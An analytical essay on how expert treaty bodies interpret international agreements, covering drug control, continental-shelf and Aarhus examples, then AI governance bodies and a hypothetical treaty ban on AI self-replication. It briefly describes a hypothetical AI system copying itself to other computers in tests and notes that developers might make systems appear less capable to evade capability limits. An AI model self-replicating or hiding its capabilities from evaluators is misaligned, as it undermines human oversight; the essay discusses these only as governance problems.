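Uruguay argued that the drug treaties exist to protect health and welfare, as the Convention's preamble states, that a regulated market serves this aim better than a criminal one, and that human rights obligations take priority if they conflict with the treaties. The appeal to purpose is reasonable as policy but weaker as treaty interpretation, because the drafters chose a specific means of protecting health, and an interpreter cannot use the treaties' purpose to override that choice. The human rights argument depends on showing that a ban on recreational cannabis violates a human right, which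 is far from settled.

Article 14 of the Convention gives the Board several steps it can take against a party whose failure to apply the treaty seriously endangers its aims:

1. It can propose consultations or ask the government to explain itself. It keeps this stage confidential.
2. It can call on the government to adopt remedial measures, or propose a joint study of the problem.
3. If the government does not respond satisfactorily, the Board can bring the matter to the attention of the parties, the Economic and Social Council and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, in which governments set drug policy.
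4. At that point it can also recommend that parties stop importing drugs from the country, exporting drugs to it, or both.

Each of these decisions needs the support of nine members, two thirds of the whole Board. The parties do not have to follow a recommendation to stop trade, and the state concerned can take the matter to the Economic and Social Council.

The Board has rarely used Article 14. Its best-known public case is Afghanistan, then the world's largest opium producer. The Board invoked the article in 2000 and brought the matter to the parties' attention the following year, but it did not recommend an embargo. It has not publicly taken the third step against Uruguay or Canada. The Deep Dive, a business news site, wrote that neither country had faced consequences from the Board. Because the first stage is confidential, outsiders cannot rule out that the Board asked for formal consultations.

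Instead, the Board has repeated its position. Researchers at WOLA, a group critical of drug prohibition in Latin America, describe its response as "cut-and-paste", appearing in every annual report since Uruguay and the first U.S. states legalised cannabis. Another critical group, the International Drug Policy Consortium, found the sections on Uruguay and the United States in the Board's 2019 report largely descriptive (IDPC). The Board warned that legalisation "may also encourage other states" to follow and to use it as a justification, according to MJBizDaily's *INCB Report*, and this is broadly what happened.

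The Board has good reasons not to recommend an embargo. Stopping exports to Canada would cut patients off from morphine and other medicines while leaving the domestic cannabis market untouched. Stopping imports from Canada would hurt its sales of medical cannabis, which the Convention allows. Many governments would probably ignore the recommendation, which would show that the Board's strongest power does not work. An embargo might make sense against a country that supplied illegal drugs to others, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over domestic policy.

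Other parties could do more than the Board, because Article 48 of the Convention sends disputes that the parties cannot settle to the International Court of Justice, much as the ILO Constitution does for labour treaties. No party has sued Canada or Uruguay. A government that did so would spend money and strain relations to stop people in another country from smoking cannabis legally.

A state that cannot accept the treaty can also lawfully withdraw and seek to rejoin with a reservation. Bolivia left the Convention in January 2012 because the treaty prohibited the traditional chewing of coca leaf, and rejoined a year later with a reservation allowing it. Under Article 50, objections from one third of the parties would have blocked the reservation, but only 15 states objected. This voting rule, which the Covenant lacks, left the decision to the parties rather than the Board. Canada and Uruguay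 have so far chosen to remain parties and breach the Convention, at least on the Board's reading, which takes less effort than leaving and rejoining.

### The continental shelf: a benefit that depends on expert approval

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has rights to the resources of the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. If the continental margin extends further, so do the state's rights, up to limits defined in Article 76. The state must send its data on those limits to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS), whose 21 members are experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography. Woker, a law of the sea scholar, notes that seven-member subcommissions examine the data and submit draft recommendations to the full commission.

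The CLCS adopts recommendations by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. In 2011 it approved its recommendations on an Indonesian claim north-west of Sumatra by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf).

The state, not the CLCS, then sets the limits. Under Article 76(8), limits set "on the basis of" the recommendations are "final and binding". An earlier draft required only that the state take the recommendations into account, which would have left it more discretion. If the state disagrees with the recommendations, it must make a revised or new submission within a reasonable time.

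In 2001 Russia made the first submission by any state, claiming a large area of the Arctic that extended to the North Pole. The claim depended on a legal classification as well as on geology. Under Article 76, a state's shelf may normally extend up to 350 nautical miles from the coast or 100 nautical miles beyond the 2,500-metre depth line, whichever is further. On "submarine ridges" only the 350-mile limit applies, but this restriction does not cover "submarine elevations that are natural components of the continental margin", such as plateaux and banks. Russia therefore had much to gain from showing that the Lomonosov and Mendeleev ridges were such elevations.

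In 2002 the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS) recommended that Russia revise its submission for the central Arctic. Russia sent research expeditions to collect more data rather than declare its limits final against that recommendation. It filed a revised submission in 2015, which the CLCS was still examining four years later, according to the commission's *Progress of work in the Commission* (2019). The CLCS accepted most of the claim in February 2023, and within days Russia filed a new submission on part of the remainder.

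Here too the state that disagreed made most of the changes, but the experts also changed their conclusion after it brought evidence. Changing experts' minds with evidence is easier in a dispute about rock samples than in one about whether a treaty covers people abroad. Russia also had a strong incentive to persist, because it could not obtain final limits without the CLCS.

A state that rejects a recommendation gives up that finality. Other states can keep disputing where its seabed ends and the international seabed, which no state owns, begins, so oil and mining companies have to accept the risk that the boundary will move. The state also exposes itself to competing claims, though an approved limit would not fully prevent these because the recommendations do not settle boundaries between neighbours. Denmark and Canada, for example, both claim parts of the Arctic seabed that Russia also claims.

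A state that rejects the recommendations of the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS) does not lose its rights to the seabed by doing so. Article 77 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides that a coastal state's rights do not depend on any proclamation. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in a case between Bangladesh and Myanmar, that the right to a shelf beyond 200 miles does not depend on the CLCS either. Brazil took advantage of this in 2010, when its government announced that it would decide on requests for research throughout the area it had originally claimed, part of which the CLCS had rejected in 2007. From 2015 Brazil also sent in revised submissions, seeking the experts' approval while acting on its own reading.

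The CLCS also has no power to check whether the limits a state finally declares are "on the basis of" its recommendations. A government could depart from them slightly and still call its limits final, and it would be up to other states to object. By early 2024, states had used only 12 of the CLCS's 40 recommendations to establish final and binding limits. Some of the delay comes from disagreement, but states also wait for other reasons, such as an unresolved boundary with a neighbour.

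The United States, which has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, announced the limits of its extended continental shelf in December 2023 without a CLCS recommendation. It can claim the seabed under customary law, but it cannot rely on the CLCS procedure to make those limits binding on other states.

### What refusal costs

The EU and Russia both went back to the experts because each wanted something that only its treaty's procedure could provide. The EU wanted the other parties to declare that it complied, and Russia wanted a final limit. The Narcotics Control Board, by contrast, was not prepared to withhold anything that Canada or Uruguay wanted.

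The design of the bodies does not fully explain these outcomes, because the states were asked to give up different things. The EU had to amend a regulation, and Russia had to produce more data, while Canada and Uruguay would have had to close legal markets that their legislatures had created. The Aarhus procedure has also failed to persuade Bulgaria, which faced the same sanctions as the EU but apparently cared less about them.

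| Body | Who may overrule the experts | By what vote | What refusal costs the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Compliance Committee | The Meeting of the Parties, by not endorsing a finding | Endorsement is by consensus or, failing that, three quarters of the votes cast, so just over a quarter can block it | Criticism, a formal caution and, at worst, suspension of rights and privileges |
| International Narcotics Control Board | No body reviews its reading directly; the state can take an embargo recommendation to the Economic and Social Council, and another party can go to the International Court of Justice | A simple majority in the Council or the Court; the Board itself needs 9 of its 13 members to act under Article 14 | Yearly public criticism; an embargo is possible, but the Board did not recommend one even against Afghanistan |
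| Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf | Nobody, but the state can return with a revised submission | Two thirds of the CLCS members present and voting | Final and binding limits; the state keeps its underlying rights to the seabed |

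## Who could interpret an AI red line today, and with what authority?

Governments have not yet brought into force any worldwide treaty that contains an AI red line, so there is no expert treaty body to interpret one. Three existing bodies come closest:

- A UN panel of scientists is independent, but it may not tell governments what to do.
- A conference of governments under a Council of Europe treaty could recommend interpretations, but it has never met because the treaty is not in force.
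- The European Commission has published a detailed reading of AI bans that are already law, though only inside the EU, and the EU's Court of Justice can override it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality. The first members include scientists from the United States and China.

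These rules protect independence somewhat better than those of the Human Rights Committee, whose members need a nomination from their own government. But the Panel's mandate is much narrower. The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Each year it publishes one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add thematic briefs if it thinks them necessary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The Panel would exceed that mandate if it announced that a government had crossed a red line.

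The Panel could still establish facts that a red line depends on. Suppose a treaty banned AI systems that replicate themselves without human approval. The Panel could report whether researchers had seen a system copy itself to another computer. But it has no mandate to interpret the treaty, so it could not settle whether the ban covers a system that copies itself only after a person has rented the server. In practice the factual and legal questions would overlap, because scientists have to decide what counts as replication before they can look for it.

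The resolution also limits the Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel could not assess the autonomous weapons that the Human Rights Committee addressed in paragraph 65 of General Comment 36.

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), the preliminary report warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the science is here" and "what we do with it is now up to all of us", as UN News reported. His remark fairly describes how the resolution divides the work between scientists and governments.

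The Panel makes no rulings, and nobody has formal power to overrule it. Governments can give their views when its co-chairs report to the Assembly, up to twice a year. Through the Assembly, they may also decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during a review at the 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The secretariat has to support the Panel from existing resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. A government that disliked the Panel's findings could not reverse them, but it could argue for a narrower mandate or give no money.

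### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Legal scholars generally regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio.

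The treaty does not itself ban any use of AI. Article 16(4) comes closest, providing that each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that each party decides for itself what is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or a milder measure. Parties should consider a ban only when they judge the risk unacceptable, and should have procedures for reviewing and possibly reversing it. If one government bans facial recognition in public places and another permits it after a serious assessment, both have complied with Article 16(4). A government that permits it could be in breach only if it had made no assessment, or had not made one in good faith.

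The scope of the AI Convention would also exclude many of the red lines that people propose:

- The treaty does not cover national defence.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

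A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would fall under the first exclusion, and a rule against building a dangerous model inside a laboratory might fall under the third.

Under Article 23 of the AI Convention, its Conference of the Parties, which consists of government representatives, may make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the treaty. The Explanatory Report describes these recommendations as a joint expression of opinion that is not legally binding but that the parties should take into account in good faith.

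A recommendation from the Conference could nevertheless have more legal authority than anything the Human Rights Committee publishes, because it would come from the parties. If it expressed their agreement, a court could treat it as a subsequent agreement, as the International Court of Justice did with conference decisions in its climate opinion. The AI Convention does not specify what majority a recommendation needs. It requires consensus only for the Conference's rules of procedure, which will presumably set the majority. If those rules allow majority voting, outvoted parties could object that there was no agreement, as they could under the Aarhus Convention.

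Independent experts have only a small part in this system. The Conference may propose ways to "engage relevant expertise" to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. Each party must also have at least one national body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, although the Explanatory Report allows this body to be part of a government department. These national bodies would do most of the everyday interpreting, and the treaty does not require them to agree with each other. While the treaty was still a draft, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, hoped that "dynamic interpretation by the future Conference" would strengthen it over time.

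A party that rejected the Conference's interpretation would have several options:

- It could consider the recommendation in good faith and then not follow it.
- It could negotiate with the parties that disagree, or ask the Conference to help in what the Explanatory Report calls a "non-binding, consultative capacity".
- It could change its declaration on private companies, since each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles to them or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second.
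- It could leave the treaty on three months' notice.

A party to the AI Convention could not take a dispute to court unless the other side agreed, because Article 29 provides only for negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". It also could not exclude a provision by reservation, since the Convention allows only one kind of reservation, for federal states whose regions control some of the subject matter.

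None of this machinery exists yet. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty can enter into force no sooner than three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 23 October, the AI Convention would not have entered into force before February 2027.

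Portfolio reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mainly lets governments show support for regulating AI. Portfolio gives two possible reasons for the delay in ratification. Ratifying may require parliamentary votes and new laws, and governments may be wary of a Conference that would interpret the treaty and monitor how they apply it. The first reason seems more likely to explain most of the delay, because the Conference could not compel anyone. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

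### The European Commission's guidelines

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

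Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the law. The Commission published its guidelines on the Act's banned AI practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. It described them as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation "reserved for the Court of Justice" (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, calls them the Commission's first interpretation of the bans and notes that the Commission may amend them in light of court cases or enforcement (*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

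The ban on reading emotions at work shows how much such an interpretation can matter. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not specify what kind of data the systems must use. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions or voices, so software that looks for anger in employees' emails falls outside it. The Commission has good grounds for this, because the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that relies on biometric data. But Article 5 does not use that term, and a trade union could reasonably argue that lawmakers meant the ban to be wider.

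The union or an affected worker could complain to the national authority that enforces the ban. If the dispute reached a national court, the judges could ask the Court of Justice what Article 5 means, and a court of last instance would normally have to ask. The answer would bind the national court. A government that thought the Commission's reading too strict could refuse to apply it, and the Commission could then sue that government in the Court of Justice. In the 1989 *Grimaldi* case, the Court decided that national judges must take the Commission's non-binding recommendations into consideration. Judges would probably treat these guidelines similarly.

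The Commission has political interests in how companies apply the AI Act, so its guidelines are not expert interpretations like those of the Human Rights Committee. The AI Act also creates a panel of independent scientific experts, but the panel mainly advises on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, rather than interpreting the bans. The Commission must review the list of bans every year and may propose changes, but these take effect only if the European Parliament and the member governments adopt them.

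### What draft AI treaties would give to experts

Several groups outside government have proposed treaties that would give technical experts far more power than any of these bodies has. No government has adopted one as its negotiating position.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes draft articles and envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft's main red line is a ban on training an AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations would be allowed only under monitoring. A new technical body would verify compliance,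 mainly by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

A numerical limit needs much less interpretation than the phrase "compatible with human rights". If a state disputes that a training run exceeded 10^24 operations, the argument is about measurement. But a fixed limit goes out of date as developers learn to build stronger systems with less computation, so someone must be able to lower it. Letting technical staff do so alone may bind states to a limit they never accepted, while requiring governments to approve each change allows them to block it.

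MIRI's draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That rule has no numerical threshold, so somebody would have to decide whether a paper on more efficient training is forbidden research or ordinary computer science. States would probably dispute those decisions more than the computing limits.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Above a certain amount of computing power, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Deciding whether a risk is unacceptable involves values as well as facts, so the overseers would have wide discretion. But the existing institutes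 are mostly government bodies whose staff do not serve in a personal capacity, so a government whose company had to pause could say that rival governments had made the decision.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and several co-authors, deals more directly with disagreement. It proposes an international AI safety commission to administer limits on computing power and a separate tribunal to settle disputes. This resembles the EU, where one body applies the rules and a court has the last word on what they mean. The plan would also need states to accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, which the parties to the Covenant did not do.

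### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures had signed it. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026" and to make sure the red lines were operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms.

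The call does not list the red lines. Its organisers suggested examples separately, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance and on systems that replicate themselves without permission. They also wrote that the parties to a treaty should set up an independent body to oversee it. They did not say whether that body's interpretations would bind a state that disagreed.

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The AI Convention contains no red lines and had one ratification in late October 2026. The talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty.

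The UN resolution that created the scientific panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Red lines could be one of those areas, but the resolution does not mention them or call for treaty negotiations.

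## How much weight would an expert AI body's reading carry against a state that disputes it?

An expert committee's reading of an AI red line would probably deserve a lot of weight on what an AI system did in tests, and less on how much risk is too much. On what the treaty's words mean, its weight should depend on the quality of its legal reasoning. How far a state could reject the reading without consequences would depend mostly on the treaty's design. The dispute that follows is hypothetical.

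### A hypothetical ban on self-replication

Sixty states have joined a treaty that bans deploying AI systems "capable of autonomous self-replication", a phrase the treaty does not define. Each party must also stop companies on its territory from deploying such systems. A committee of 18 experts monitors the treaty.

A company has built a system that copied itself to another computer and started running there in 12 of 20 controlled test runs. The committee votes 14 to 4 that the ban covers any system that succeeds in more than half of such runs, so it covers this one. Thirty parties agree, 25 say nothing and 5 object. One of the objectors, the state that hosts the company, argues that the commercial version has safeguards that block copying, so the system is not "capable" of replicating once deployed.

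The closest real text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They were not drafting a treaty, and they did not specify how often a system must succeed before it counts as "able".

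National law would not help much with that word either. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the sampled governments' prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly cover particular uses, whereas the international debate on red lines is mostly about what systems can do. An interpreter would therefore find little practice by the parties on a capability ban.

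### A measurement, a threshold and a legal meaning

The committee's ruling, adopted in one vote, combines a measurement (12 successes in 20 runs), a threshold (more than half) and a legal interpretation (a system that passes the threshold in a laboratory is "capable" under the treaty). A government could accept any one of these and reject the others.

The committee has its strongest claim to deference on the measurement, because its members know how to build a test, keep it from leaking onto the internet and tell a real copy from a broken one. Most foreign ministries do not. Even so, if the runs are independent, 12 successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate of about 39% to 78%, using a standard 95% interval, so the result does not show whether the system is above the committee's threshold. A state that raised this objection would have a good argument, and the committee could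 answer it by running more tests. With 120 successes in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, which would settle the point.

The result also depends on how much money and how many passwords the testers give the system, and whether they switch off its safeguards. A company that wants to stay under the capability limit has a reason to make its system look less able than it is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts this among the main problems with capability bans, because nobody has a specification of capability levels that holds up against people trying to get around it.

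The committee's 50% threshold is a different kind of decision, because it depends on how much risk the parties will accept in return for useful systems. Nothing about self-replication changes at 50%. A system that succeeds 40% of the time falls below the threshold, but if it tries ten times, the chance that at least one copy gets out is over 99%. The threshold is far too lenient if the danger is that a single copy escapes, but it might be reasonable if the drafters were worried only about systems that replicate reliably. Computer scientists have no special authority on how much risk to accept unless the parties gave it to them.

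The outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. The survey of middle powers describes the red-line debate as largely placing it on developers, who would have to show before release that a model lacks the dangerous capability. Under that rule, the company loses if the true rate might be 78%. If the committee has to prove that the system is over the line, the company wins because the rate might be 39%. The hypothetical treaty has no rule on this, and the committee chose one without saying so.

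The Vienna Convention's rules determine the legal meaning, but in ordinary English "capable" does not require reliability. A basketball player who makes four free throws in ten is capable of making one. This supports the committee's conclusion about the company's system, but not the number. The objector's best textual argument concerns the word "systems". The company deploys a model together with its safeguards, and if the system includes both, the committee tested something the company does not sell. The committee can reply that the drafters banned deploying a capable system, not just the act of replicating, and that the objector's reading would let any developer escape the ban by adding a filter that somebody later removes.

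I think the committee has the stronger argument if the safeguards are easy to remove, and the objector does if they are not, so part of the legal dispute depends on a technical question. The members' technical background could also help in interpreting "capable" if the parties used the word as AI researchers do. The Vienna Convention gives effect to a special meaning, but someone would have to show that the parties intended it.

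### The same ruling under five treaties

Under every design, the objecting state must obey the ban and interpret it in good faith. If the committee is right about what the ban means, the state breaches the treaty by letting the company deploy the system, whatever powers the committee has. The design determines who can establish the breach and what happens if the state denies it.

If the committee may only give advice, like the UN's scientific panel, the objector has no duty to accept the ruling or even answer it. It could add that an advisory body has no mandate to interpret the treaty, so the legal part of the ruling counts for little more than a scholar's opinion. The test results would still be evidence, and the 30 supporters could cite them in a protest. Refusal would cause the objector some embarrassment. The company might suffer more if customers or insurers took the results seriously.

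A committee with powers like those of the Human Rights Committee would add procedural duties. The objecting state would have to report on how it applies the ban, and it would probably have to consider in good faith any finding about its own conduct, though it would not have to agree. As in the earlier example of a treaty with 100 parties, the objections rule out an authentic interpretation, so the 30 endorsements can support the committee's reading but cannot make it authentic.

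A state that refused would then face criticism at each review, though it could dispute some of that too. *The Influence of Politics* (Zyberi and Salama, 2023) reports that some states say even the human rights committees' follow-up procedures have no basis in the treaties. The larger risk would be a lawsuit at home, and its outcome would depend on the country. *Hope for Human Rights*, published by C-Fam, an advocacy group that opposes what it sees as overreach by the committees, reports that courts in Mexico, Peru and Chile played down the committees' authority in abortion cases, while courts in Colombia, Argentina and Brazil cited them as authoritative or at least persuasive.

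A treaty that lets any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice would change the objector's legal position much more. One of the 30 supporters could sue, probably without having to show that the system had harmed it, since the Court let Belgium sue Senegal over a duty that each party to the torture convention owes to all the others. A judgment would bind the objector, and so would an interim order to keep the system off the market while the case continued.

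The Court could give great weight to the committee's work without adopting its whole ruling. It could hold that "capable" covers systems that replicate at a substantial rate in realistic tests, and find that this system does, without deciding whether the threshold is 50%. The objecting state would lose, but the threshold would remain open for the next system, much as the limits of the right to strike did in 2026.

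The drawbacks are delay and weak enforcement. Guinea filed the *Diallo* case in 1998 and won on the merits in 2010. An AI system would be obsolete long before a case that slow was decided, so the interim order is the useful part. If the objector ignored the judgment, the winning state could go to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China, the states most likely to host the company, can both veto a resolution there, as the United States did after losing to Nicaragua in 1986.

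Under a fourth design, the committee's finding binds all the parties unless they vote it down. In ordinary treaty law, a party that says nothing has not agreed, but here its silence lets the finding stand, because it accepted the voting rule when it joined. The outcome depends heavily on which rule the drafters chose.

| Voting rule | If the 25 silent parties do not vote | If all 25 side with the objectors |
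|---|---|---|
| Finding stands unless a majority of all 60 parties reject it | Stands (5 against; rejection needs 31) | Stands (30 against) |
| Finding stands unless two thirds of all parties reject it | Stands (5 against; rejection needs 40) | Stands (30 against) |
| Finding stands unless every party rejects it | Stands | Stands |
| Finding takes effect only if three quarters of votes cast endorse it | Takes effect (30 of 35, or 86%) | Fails (30 of 60, or 50%) |
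| Finding takes effect only if no party objects | Fails | Fails |

With 30 firm supporters, the objectors cannot overturn the finding under any of the first three rules, even if they win over every silent government. Under the three-quarters rule, borrowed from the Aarhus Convention, they would need only six silent parties to turn up and vote with them, because 30 votes out of 41 is about 73%.

A state that objects and loses under such a rule must comply or be in breach, and it cannot claim that it never consented. It can still attack the institution. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the strictest version, in which members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The United States, which complained that the WTO's Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate, blocked new appointments to it. By December 2019 the body had too few members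 to hear an appeal, so a losing state could stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

The MIRI draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the AI proposal closest to this design. Its technical body could change definitions and limits on computing power unless a member of the Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, vetoed the change. In an emergency, the technical body's head could change certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. If the objector in the hypothetical case were the United States or China, it could cancel the ruling alone, but any other state would have no vote.

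The fifth design ties access to markets or computing power to compliance. The objector's legal duties might be no greater than under a human-rights-style committee, because other states can make the committee's reading a condition of entry to their own markets without anyone's permission. The company would then have to meet the threshold in 30 countries or stop selling there. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, notes that middle powers could require AI agents to meet certain standards before entering their markets. The objector could complain that the restrictions break trade rules, though trade agreements usually have exceptions for safety and security.

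The consequences of refusal depend on which countries make up the 30. If they include the countries that make advanced chips, the company could go out of business. If they are mostly small markets, the company could ignore them. If the objecting state supplies the chips or cloud services, it could threaten the supporters instead.

Scher and colleagues' draft would go much further. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate the relevant AI chips. The Council could respond to a violation by calling for sanctions or requiring a state to give up hardware. As a last resort, parties could use cyberattacks or military force against a state that was trying to build superintelligence. A state could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters.

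That draft addresses a danger it describes as comparable to nuclear war, and most red lines would not justify such a severe penalty. The severity also makes mistakes in the ruling far more harmful. If the committee's finding rests on 20 test runs and an unexplained threshold, cutting off a country's chips because of it is much harder to justify than publishing it. Supporters might also hesitate to impose the penalty, as the narcotics board has hesitated to use its embargo power.

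### The case for deferring to the experts

The basic argument for giving weight to a committee's reading is that the parties gave the committee the job of monitoring the treaty. The International Court of Justice used this argument in *Diallo*. States that object usually reply, as France did in 1995, that a mandate to monitor is not a mandate to decide. That is correct, but a state that helped to elect 18 experts to monitor a ban can hardly treat their conclusion as an outsider's opinion, and it should at least have to answer their reasons.

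Expertise is a stronger argument for deferring to an AI body than it was for deferring to the Human Rights Committee. Judges and diplomats can interpret the word "liberty" as well as most committee members can, but they cannot run a replication test. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is sceptical about how much authority expertise would give such a body. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) he places the idea of a group of global experts governing AI in a long tradition of technological internationalism, which he associates with "a certain class of intellectuals". He also sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

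His political point looks right at present, since governments have given no international AI body such powers. It leaves open whether experts deserve deference on particular questions, and the answer differs for measurements and thresholds. A government that rejects the test results should have to produce better tests, but one that rejects the threshold is disagreeing about acceptable risk, which it can do without technical evidence of its own.

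Many of the people who know most about frontier AI systems work for the companies that build them, or did until recently. A committee that excludes people with industry ties may therefore lack current knowledge. If it includes them, an objecting state will say that a competitor's former employees condemned its company. Disclosure rules help, but they will not remove the suspicion.

One argument for giving weight to the expert body's reading is consistency. If 60 governments each read "capable" differently, companies would deploy from the most lenient country. Consistency matters more for self-replication than for most subjects because a system that copies itself can spread across borders. But a committee that chose the wrong threshold would apply it everywhere. A court could also provide consistency, and its judgment would bind the states in the case.

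Speed may be the most persuasive argument for an expert body in this field. When the autonomous weapons talks ended in November 2026 with a two-year extension, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A committee can meet within days. Scher and colleagues would give a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and 5 days to explain itself, compared with 10 days to explain under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

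The things that make a ruling persuasive, such as consultation and repeated tests, take time. The draft's 30-day limit is a sensible compromise because it lets the experts act quickly on a danger, but the result does not become permanent just because nobody had time to object.

### The case against deferring

The oldest and still most serious objection is that the state never consented to the committee's reading. Half of the 60 parties have not endorsed it, and the objector joined a treaty that contained the word "capable" and no percentage. The committee can answer that the objector did consent to the ban, and that the other parties never agreed to let each government decide what the ban covers. If the objector's reading is self-serving, accepting it overrides the other parties' consent too. This answer works for the legal meaning, because every party accepted the text, but it works badly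 for the threshold, which nobody accepted.

Lord Hoffmann in *Jones* and Judge Tomka in the right to strike case both criticized committees for weak legal method. A committee of computer scientists could easily do worse, since its members may not know that treaty interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and gives negotiating records only a secondary role. This is the easiest objection to fix, because the parties could reserve some seats for lawyers or have a separate legal panel draft the interpretive part of a ruling. But the lawyers might then quietly make the decisions on risk as well.

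Critics of the UN human rights committees often accuse them of overreach, meaning that they create obligations in the name of interpretation. *Hope for Human Rights* makes this accusation. *New Proposals for Human Rights Treaty Body Reform*, a law journal article by two former fellows of a human rights organisation, blames both the committee members' conduct and the negligence of the states parties, which it says leaves a "vacuum of authority". The point about negligence is a fair reply to some of the complaints, because governments that say nothing when a committee publishes a controversial reading leave the committee to fill the gap.

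In the hypothetical case, the threshold is most open to this charge, because the committee has in effect added a number to the treaty. The committee could reply that anyone who applies the word "capable" has to draw a line somewhere, and that the objecting state draws one too when it lets the company go ahead. I find this a convincing defence of drawing a line in one case, but it does not justify announcing a general rule for every future system, which is closer to legislation.

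The last objection concerns whether states would join. Finke considers an agreement in which an expert council decides when limits on AI development may be relaxed. He expects that governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or weigh the risks differently, for example by caring more about unemployment than about rogue AI. They would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

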